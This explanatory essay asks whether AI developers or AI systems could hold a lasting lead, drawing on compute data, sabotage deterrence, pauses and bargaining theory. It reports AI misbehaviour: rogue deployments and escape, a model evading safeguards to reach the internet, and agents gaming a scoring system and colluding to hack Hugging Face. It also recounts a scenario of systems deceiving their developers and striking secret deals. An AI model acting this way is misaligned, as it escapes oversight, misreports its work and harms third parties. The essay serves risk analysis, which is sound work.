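Leads between AI developers are a better guide than leads between states to what an AI system might inherit. At the end of 2025, no developer was close to a monopoly on compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
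| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The world's stock of AI compute has been roughly tripling each year. At that rate, a leader that owned every AI chip but could get no new ones would have about a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. To keep a permanent lead in compute, it would need to control the supply of new chips.

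OpenAI and Anthropic don't own most of the chips they use. The five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and most of them rent some of it out. Owners can move compute from one developer to another quickly. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic.

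Higher revenue hasn't made a lead permanent either. Anthropic's revenue was far below OpenAI's at the start of 2024, but Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) shows that Anthropic had nearly closed the gap by August 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If their compute grew at the same rates, Anthropic would make up its end-of-2025 compute deficit in about 16 months.

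In Sytsma's model, a follower with less income buys less hardware and falls further behind. Anthropic avoided this partly because a company can raise money against future income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) treats Anthropic's expansion as evidence that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But Anthropic and OpenAI can use the same investors and chip makers, while rival economies may have to rely mostly on their own. What happened between these companies is therefore weak evidence of whether a follower state would keep falling behind as Sytsma's model predicts.

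Competition for chips may become harsher. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because other users had most of the compute. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world total triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that, neither could grow much faster than chip production without taking compute from the other.

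### Catching up with less compute

A follower may not need as much compute as the leader if algorithms keep improving. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance requires less compute, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget yields better performance, so the largest developer also moves ahead.

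Suppose B's developer has a tenth of the compute that A's developer has, and both have the same algorithms, which become three times more efficient each year. With fixed hardware, B reaches A's present level in about two years. If efficiency improved ninefold a year, B would need only about one year. This would halve A's lead in time, but A's developer would still have ten times as much compute. Algorithmic progress helps B most if B needs a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to repair its own software, and much less if the outcome depends on which system is better at the time.

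Some evidence suggests that followers can stay close to the leaders while spending far less on compute. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute for research and development at $4.1 billion, compared with $0.18 billion for China's Z.ai. Yet Epoch AI places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The spending figures cover different periods, and Z.ai may have learned from other companies' models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of efficiency.

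Equally good systems can also differ in how much work they do. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it seemed to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to the essay on Sytsma's model, such efficiency can close the gap in capability while leaving gaps in deployment and infrastructure. If A and B are equally good but A has the hardware to run ten times as many copies, A can do ten times as much work. In a conflict with B, it could search ten times as much code for flaws.

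### When the competitor is the AI system

For a deployed system, both of Sytsma's loops depend on its developer, which receives customers' payments, collects the data from their use, and decides what to do with the chips. In the simulations, a hardware lead takes about two to seven years to halve without reinvestment. A's developer could take away all of A's hardware in a day. Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage sets aside large shocks from outside the economy, but removing A's hardware would be an ordinary decision by its developer.

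Strong feedback loops may prolong a developer's lead while shortening A's own time in the lead. If A earns a great deal, its developer can afford to train a successor sooner, using what it learned from A's deployment. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, though it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. On that trend, a system trained six months after A would have at least twice as much training compute.

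If A gains control of its developer's budget and hardware, however, it could spend the income on copies of itself or on further training. A state has citizens to support, and Sytsma's upper limit for reinvestment corresponds to 10 per cent of national income. A system whose only goal is to have theorems proved might reinvest nearly everything beyond its running costs. A's lead could therefore grow where a state's would fade, although a rival system with the same freedom could reinvest just as heavily.

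### A system without a developer

A system could also try to operate without its developer's permission. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built RepliBench to test the skills a system would need to do this, including getting its own trained parameters out of a controlled environment, installing itself on new machines, and obtaining money or compute.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines a similar danger inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR defines a "rogue deployment" as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.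 The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, but could redact information about themselves or withdraw without explanation.

A small rogue deployment would have very little compute compared with a developer. Suppose A escapes and obtains the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, about 0.6 per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre. At the same price per unit of compute, renting A's hardware would cost up to about $500 million a year. A could avoid the rent by stealing the hardware, but the owners could take it back once they noticed.

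If A rents its compute, it has to earn enough to expand. A developer whose compute quadruples every year grows by about 41 per cent a quarter. To keep the same size relative to that developer, with rents unchanged, A would need to take in at least $1.41 each quarter for every dollar it spent on compute, and spend all of it on compute for the next quarter. A could earn that much only while its work was much better or cheaper than that of other AI. Once developers sold access to better systems, customers would have less reason to pay A, and if A trained itself to keep up, it would have less compute for paid work.

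Governments and chip owners could make this harder by checking who rents large amounts of compute and refusing to sell new chips to unknown buyers. A would then fall further behind with each new generation of hardware. Its prospects would be better if developers stopped expanding, perhaps because a government had ordered them to slow down. If their compute stayed constant while A's grew by 10 per cent a quarter, A's compute would double relative to theirs in less than two years.

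## Can those behind copy, sabotage or slow the leader?

A follower that can't match the leader's spending can still close the gap by copying the leader's technology or damaging its data centres. The gap may also narrow if the leader slows down, either by choice or because a government requires it.

### Copying the system or copying its work

A's weights, the parameters it learned in training, are stored in computer files. Someone who steals those files has A itself, including its skills and terminal goal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a thief could also modify the model and remove its safeguards.

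Suppose A's goal is to have theorems proved, and B's developer steals A's weights and runs them unchanged. A's developer loses its lead in software, but the theft advances A's goal because the copy proves more theorems in a second data centre. The theft sets back that goal only if B's developer retrains the copy, or if the goal depends on which copy proves the theorems.

Stolen ideas, such as A's training methods, don't spread A's goal in this way. B's developer can use them to build B sooner and try to give it any goal. Ideas are also hard to protect because researchers carry them in their heads. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an American company who visits a rival country, where officials demand confidential ideas before letting the researcher leave.

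A follower can also copy a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on a better one's answers. TokenFeed reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for busy customers. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the figures don't show how much the three companies' models improved as a result.

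CEPA, an American foreign-policy institute, doubts that copying explains the Chinese companies' success. It notes that DeepSeek's founder reportedly built his research team from people trained in China, and expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years whatever the United States withholds. If so, blocking distillation would delay these companies but not stop them.

Distillation involves a delay because the follower can't start until it has access to the better model. If A's developer uses A privately for four months before release, and a follower then takes two months to collect answers and train on them, the follower is at least six months behind. A follower that relied on distillation alone would therefore find it hard to overtake, but one that also did good research of its own could use distillation to catch up and then move ahead.

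Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and wants the United States to protect its compute lead. In one of the company's scenarios for 2028, which TokenFeed summarises, the United States closes loopholes in its chip export controls and passes laws against distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead.

Stopping a determined state from stealing weights would be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues think that it could take years of extreme effort, and that developers would have to move their staff to an isolated site and lose many of their foreign researchers. Instead, they recommend security strong enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. They also suggest that developers could claim to have hidden backdoors in their weights, so that a thief could never fully trust a stolen model.

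According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. A successful thief would still need enough hardware to run as many copies as the leader does.

Copying does not limit what A can do, but it gives A's developer closer competitors and may give A more rivals with other goals.

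### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Sabotage would set the leader back directly. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bid for dominance would expect its rivals to disable its project before it was finished.

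They believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A rival has reason to attack whether or not it expects the leading state to keep control of a superintelligence. If the state keeps control, it could dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.

The possible attacks escalate, starting with spying on developers' messages. Next, hackers or insiders could secretly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. Further steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the secret attacks to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment. Because training runs are unpredictable, a developer might blame a disappointing result on bad luck, and sabotage doesn't deter a developer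 that never suspects it.

The proposal has three main requirements:

- **Visible progress.** Rivals must be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest spying, inspections, and AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules.
- **Vulnerable data centres.** A state that could protect its project would have little to fear. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want states to agree not to try, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.
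- **Credible threats.** Each side must know that the other is able and willing to attack, and which actions would lead to which response. To limit the harm if deterrence fails, Hendrycks and colleagues would put data centres far from cities.

Visibility may be the hardest of these to achieve. Satellites can detect a new data centre, but not a better algorithm in an old one. At the pace Davidson and Houlden estimate for the start of fully automated research, software would improve more than sixfold in a month. A rival that took a month to notice the change and decide how to respond might act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy, since one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. They add that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections.

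This reply is in some tension with their case against a voluntary moratorium. They say that a moratorium without verification would fail because each side would fear the other's secret work, but MAIM also requires each side to detect secret work. Under MAIM, however, a state can act on its suspicions without anyone's agreement, which makes the threat easier to carry out but also makes an attack on a harmless project more likely.

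A strike could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, especially when a state can't credibly promise not to use AI to dominate its rivals. They still think carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by improving cyberattacks, so that states rarely have to consider missiles.

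Another weakness is that sabotage may only delay a project. Suppose each attack sets the leader back two months and the follower can repeat it every four months. The leader then progresses at half speed, and a follower that keeps its normal pace closes a six-month gap in a year. If the leader retaliates just as effectively, both move at half speed and the follower doesn't catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give both sides a reason to accept verification.

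All of these threats target a state or developer, but an attack on the hardware would also stop A if A ran nowhere else. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an escaped system could copy itself to many data centres, and bombing one would then achieve little. If A learned that a rival state was considering a strike, it would have more reason to make those copies early.

### When the leader slows itself down

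When a leading developer pauses, its lead shrinks as fast as its rivals advance. If A's developer is six months ahead and stops for two months while B's developer carries on, the lead falls to four months. If A's developer works at half speed instead, it loses half a month of its lead every month and has none left after a year.

If both developers stop, the lead stays fixed. If both work at half speed, B's developer needs a year to make six months of normal progress, so the lead doubles in calendar time while the capability gap stays the same. A shared slowdown can therefore protect the leader's position, which may make followers reluctant to join.

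Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If two states both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both get less when they both race than when they both hold back.

They reject this picture because they think racing is dangerous even for the winner. If the risk of losing control of its own AI cut the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2.5, a state would do better to hold back as long as its rival did too. If it expected the rival to race, it would still race, since racing would earn it 2 points and holding back would earn it none. Each side's choice would then depend on whether it could trust the other to hold back, or check that it was doing so.

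Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made the company's willingness to pause depend on its lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This keeps Anthropic from losing its position to a less careful rival. But if two developers a few weeks apart both followed the rule, neither would pause, however dangerous their systems were.

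### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that pausing was a competitive disadvantage. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, also raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

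Anthropic's chief executive proposed a wider slowdown the same month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, distinguished "pacing" from a halt. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He set out three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have.
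2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that the second may need exemptions from competition law and the third has to deal with secret violations. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown could allow more time for safety research without making companies lose their commercial advantage or the United States lose its lead.

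On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

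The setback could be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. But according to WPXI, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of work achieves about as much as twelve weeks did then.

Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June 2026. But a developer that delays a release, unlike one that delays training, can still use the model for its own research, so it may lose customers without falling behind in technology.

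Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

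Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. A rival that can't verify a pause has little reason to match it. Evaluators inside the company could help if they were free to report what they found.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want shared standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that they don't say how to enforce the limits, and that it is unclear whether the September pause has ended. OpenAI favours setting thresholds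 by how well a model predicts text, but this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

### Would rivals abroad catch up?

A wait that applied to every American developer would leave their ranking roughly unchanged, but Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. In the worst case for the United States, a 60-day wait would stop American progress for its full length each time a new frontier model appeared. A lead of 6 to 12 months would then last for only three to six models. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research.

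Slowing the leaders may also slow their followers. *America First* suggests that coordinated pacing in the United States would probably hold back open models from other countries too, though it presents this as speculation. The argument is strongest for followers that depend on distillation, since they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. If CEPA is right about the strength of Chinese research, the effect would be weaker.

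In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that tighter chip controls can help preserve it. Mowshowitz agrees, but criticises Anthropic's strategy of leading by example because it also encourages other companies to race.

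Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would set the United States back by only 1 or 2 per cent in the race, given a tenfold advantage in compute. A mandatory wait of two or three months for each frontier model could set it back much more. The Center for American Progress, an American policy institute, has urged the United States and China to discuss slowing down together. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't limit what either side trains.

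All these pauses bind developers, but they can either restrain or help A. Rules about use restrain A directly, as when Anthropic's 14-day wait keeps a new model out of some research. A delay in training a successor helps A, because A remains its developer's best system for longer, even while B's developer catches up. If A has escaped, its developer's promises don't restrain it.

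## Would systems with different goals fight, bargain or combine?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of attack and defence doesn't allow for deals. But if A and B each control their own hardware, they could divide the available compute instead of fighting over it. Political scientists have studied why rivals, mostly states, sometimes fail to strike such bargains. Their theory applies to A and B only if they can act on their own decisions, because a system can't give away chips that its developer controls.

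### Why fighting needs an explanation

War destroys some of what both sides want. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that this makes war puzzling even between selfish enemies. If both sides can roughly foresee the outcome, they could agree to a similar division without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed.

Fearon imagines two people who can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

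More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the losses A and B would suffer from fighting, whoever wins, as shares of what is at stake. Both prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose 10 per cent of the total from fighting, both prefer any share for A between 70 and 90 per cent to war. A's greater strength lets it demand a larger share, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to fight.

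This result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that the prize can be divided. An AI system might not fit the first assumption if, for example, it values all of the world's compute far more than twice as much as half of it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that even then, both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war. A would get everything with a probability of 0.8 and B with 0.2, and nothing would be destroyed, but it would be hard to make the loser accept the result.

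Bargaining does little for B if A is far more powerful. If A were certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it would have no reason to leave B more than a tiny share. For this reason, Goldstein (2025), who applies bargaining theory to conflict between AI systems and people in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers only AI with roughly human-level power. He notes that such models don't apply to cases like people stepping on ant-hills.

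### Disagreeing about who would win

If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Fearon argues that fully rational rivals with the same information would agree on the odds, so if they disagree, it must be because each knows things the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but they often have reasons not to.

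Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew more about its own. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply claimed to be strong, and explaining the plan of attack in detail would have made it less likely to work. An AI system would have the same difficulty with software flaws. It could prove its strength by showing a rival the flaws it had found, but the rival would then repair them.

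Goldstein thinks AI systems and people are especially likely to disagree about each side's odds of winning a conflict. Scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of winning, and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Both problems would also arise between A and B. He adds that AI and people may draw different conclusions from the same data, but this may matter less between two systems trained in similar ways.

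### When the leader expects to be overtaken

Even if A and B agree on the odds, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem, and it is especially serious for a leader that expects to be weaker later.

Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1. A wins a war with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> if it fights now and *p*<sub>2</sub> if it fights later. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses *c* in a war. If A fights now, it can expect 2*p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*.

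If A keeps the peace, the most B can give it in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. B can't bind itself to any promise about the second period. When that period comes, B will offer only what A could get by fighting then, which is *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*. A therefore fights now if

2*p*<sub>1</sub> − *c* > 1 + *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*, or more simply 2*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> > 1

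What A would lose in a war doesn't affect its choice between fighting now and waiting. A suffers that loss if it fights now, and loses the same amount if it waits, because B can offer A less when it knows A is reluctant to fight.

The table shows A's choice when it has an 80 per cent chance of winning now and a war costs each side 0.2.

| A's chance of winning later | Value to A of war now | Best peace B can offer | A's choice |
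|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Either |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | War |

The war in the last row leaves A with 1.4 and B with 0.2 on average. Both would do better if B could make a binding promise to give A everything in the first period and 0.6 in the second, which would leave A with 1.6 and B with 0.4. But A knows that B will need to give it only 0.2 when the second period comes.

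If A attacks, it does so because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, rather than a later attack by B. Fearon makes this argument about declining powers and gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army. He thinks this worry made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war on its own.

### What makes the leader more or less likely to attack

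The result depends on who sets the terms in the second period. If A does, it can demand *p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*, because B also wants to avoid the cost of a war. In that case, A fights now only if 2*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> is greater than 1 + 2*c*. If A's chance of winning is 0.8 now and 0.4 later, it would fight now only if the war cost each side less than 0.1.

This stricter condition is an example of a general rule Powell derives. Bargaining must break down if the rising side's power grows by more than the amount peace saves. In the last row of the table, what B can secure by fighting rises from 0.2 now to 0.4 later. This increase of 0.2 is less than the 0.4 the war would destroy, so A can keep the peace if it sets the later terms.

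A longer future makes war more attractive to A. If there are ten later periods instead of one, and A's chance of winning falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, war now is worth 8.6 to A, while the best peace B can offer is worth 7.8. A system that cares about the distant future as much as the present might therefore attack even if it expects its chance of winning to fall only slightly.

That calculation treats the damage from war as a one-time loss. If war permanently destroys a share of all future resources, patience does less to make war attractive. In Powell's version, a very patient leader that makes the offers fights only if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share destroyed. If war destroyed a fifth of those resources, the drop would have to exceed 25 percentage points.

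B can also reduce the danger by limiting its own growth. If A's later chance of winning fell only to 0.7, B could keep the peace and end up with as much as 0.6, three times what it could expect from the war. Fearon notes that rising states can have reason to give up some sources of their new strength, and that European powers sometimes compensated one another this way. B might transfer some of its chips to A, but A would need to check that B was not secretly adding others.

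Such a transfer changes the balance of power, which affects every later bargain. Fearon found in later work, which Powell extends, that rivals can avoid war through a series of small concessions as long as each one shifts power only slightly. A and B could exchange compute gradually, but an agreement about self-improvement would be harder to reach. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on whether an AI system may improve itself, because allowing limited improvement also allows a limited shift in power. He adds that AI systems sometimes gain abilities suddenly as they grow, which could shift power abruptly enough to make bargaining fail.

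A large advantage from striking first can rule out stable peace even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose A wins 80 per cent of the time if it attacks first, but only 30 per cent of the time if B does. The 50-point difference is greater than the 40 points they would together lose by fighting, so at least one of them would do better by attacking, however they divided what is at stake. A and B may be in this position if an attack is much quicker than a defence.

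Keeping the peace can also take so many resources that one side prefers war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Suppose A and B each hold half of the resources, and A has to spend a third of its half on guarding them, which leaves it with about 33 per cent of the total. A war that destroys a fifth of everything and gives A an even chance of winning the rest is worth 40 per cent on average, so A would rather fight.

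If a war did start, the two sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein points out that human enemies do this using obvious stopping points, such as coastlines or a ban on nuclear weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and its enemy gets 0.3. So a side does better by holding back only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same. AI systems have no cities or civilians, so they may share few such stopping points with people. But A and B might both recognise a rule such as leaving each other's backup copies alone.

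### How AI systems might keep promises

States can't make fully binding promises to one another because no higher authority can enforce them. AI systems might be able to make binding promises without such an authority. Yudkowsky has long expected advanced systems to reach agreements that give each at least as much as it could win by fighting. He and Nate Soares explain how in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

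One way for systems to cooperate is to read each other's code and work out what the other will do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested this idea with programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game often used to describe an AI race. They wrote a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Although each FairBot's decision depends on the other's, a theorem in mathematical logic guarantees that two FairBots can find the proofs they need and will cooperate, even if their code is written differently.

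Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real systems to rely on formal proofs, which stand in for whatever reasoning such systems would use. B would also have to show that the code A inspected was the code it was running, and that its developer couldn't change it. And A would have to predict whether B would keep its promise after becoming much more capable, which the mathematics of FairBot doesn't address because it concerns fixed programs.

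Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a second method, in which two superintelligences could supervise the construction of a successor that both trust, then hand power to it in small steps. If each transferred 1 per cent of its resources at a time, a system that cheated would gain little from any one step. Each shift in power would also be small, and Fearon found that bargaining can work under that condition. Each system would still need to be able to find any flaw that the other had hidden in the design.

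*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes such a bargain in one of its endings. The leading American and Chinese systems have both deceived their developers. They negotiate what their governments believe is an arms-control treaty, but secretly design a joint successor to serve both systems' goals. The two countries install new hardware at the same pace, so neither side has to give up its power first. The scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it shows how a deal might work but is not evidence that real systems could make one.

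The systems could also merge their goals. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal version, in which the systems read each other's code, agree on how much control over the future each could expect, and adopt a single goal that reflects the agreement. If A and B both did this, it would no longer matter which grew faster. Merging goals goes further than Bostrom's idea of an agent that writes its promises into its final goals.

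The merged goal would need careful design. Suppose A and B give theorems a weight of 0.8 and healthy lives a weight of 0.2, and each unit of compute adds one unit of value to whichever goal receives it. A system that maximised the weighted total would spend all its compute on theorems and none on healthy lives, B's goal. B would have to insist on a guaranteed fifth of the compute, or on a lottery that gave its goal a 20 per cent chance of getting all of it.

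These methods probably require systems far more capable than the ones that would first need them. A must understand how B will make decisions for years to come before it can trust B, whereas an attack requires only finding a weakness. For a period, systems might be able to disable one another but not yet make reliable agreements. A leader that expected this period to be short would have a reason to delay an attack, provided B did not overtake it in the meantime.

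An agreement between A and B might also exclude people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans couldn't take part in this kind of deal, because they can't understand an AI's mind well enough to know what it would do once it became superintelligent. If so, an agreement between the systems would not necessarily make people safer.

### Racing to commit

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. If a system binds itself to an extreme demand, its rival must either accept it or fight.

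Suppose two equally strong systems are dividing resources worth 1, and war would leave each with 0.3 on average. If neither commits in advance, they split the resources equally. Either could instead commit to fight unless it gets 0.65, and the other would then accept 0.35 because that is better than war. But if both make this commitment before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 1.3 and they fight.

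Each system does better by committing itself unless it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. If the two reason in the same way and each commits with a probability of 75 per cent, they will go to war 56 per cent of the time. Both would be better off if neither could make commitments.

Being first could be very valuable in this kind of race. A could bind itself to a demand months before B existed, and B would have to accept it or fight. B's developer might anticipate this and build B to refuse any share below one half. If A did not know about this when it made its demand, the two would be committed to war before they had communicated.

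Systems that could read each other's commitments in time would be less likely to clash, because the second to commit could adjust its demand. But a system might avoid looking, since a threat it hasn't seen can't influence it. Commitments could also include a fallback, such as an equal split if the two demands are incompatible. But both sides would have to adopt compatible fallbacks, and a fallback that makes a clash less harmful may encourage them to demand more.

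Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts from games in which each player's program can read the others' and relaxes several assumptions. In the resulting model, players don't necessarily reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Capable systems could therefore commit to demands they would regret, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a good agreement.

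### Coordination among one developer's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident provides some evidence about whether AI agents can organise themselves without people's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how these agents worked together.

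OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days, according to Shivam in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. Many thought their problems were impossible and tried to trick the automatic scoring system instead. They shared what they learned and divided the work. One agent gave out about 10 per cent of the assignments posted while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. About 700 agents eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

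Some agents put the group's success ahead of their own. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, hesitated, and then agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. But the *Brief independent investigation* also records an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to join.

These agents had little to bargain over. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that a single unreleased OpenAI model was behind the attack, while a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 per cent of the malicious activity. Most of the agents were therefore copies of one model, with the same training and similar tasks. A trick that fooled the scoring system for one agent could help the others, and no agent risked losing resources to a partner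 that grew stronger.

The incident is better evidence about how A's copies would treat each other than about how A and B would. Grace pointed out that copies serving different people may not act as one strategic unit. OpenAI's agents worked for one developer, but they began to act as a group without being told to, even though they were in separate test runs. This makes it more plausible that thousands of copies of A would act together against a rival. To learn whether A and B would cooperate, researchers would need to have systems with conflicting goals compete for the same resources and check whether they kept their agreements after one became stronger.

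The investigation also shows that people are far from being able to verify an AI system's promises. Mother Jones reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, even though it was one of the models involved. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected it if it had.

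## If no system can remove the others, does an early share of resources last?

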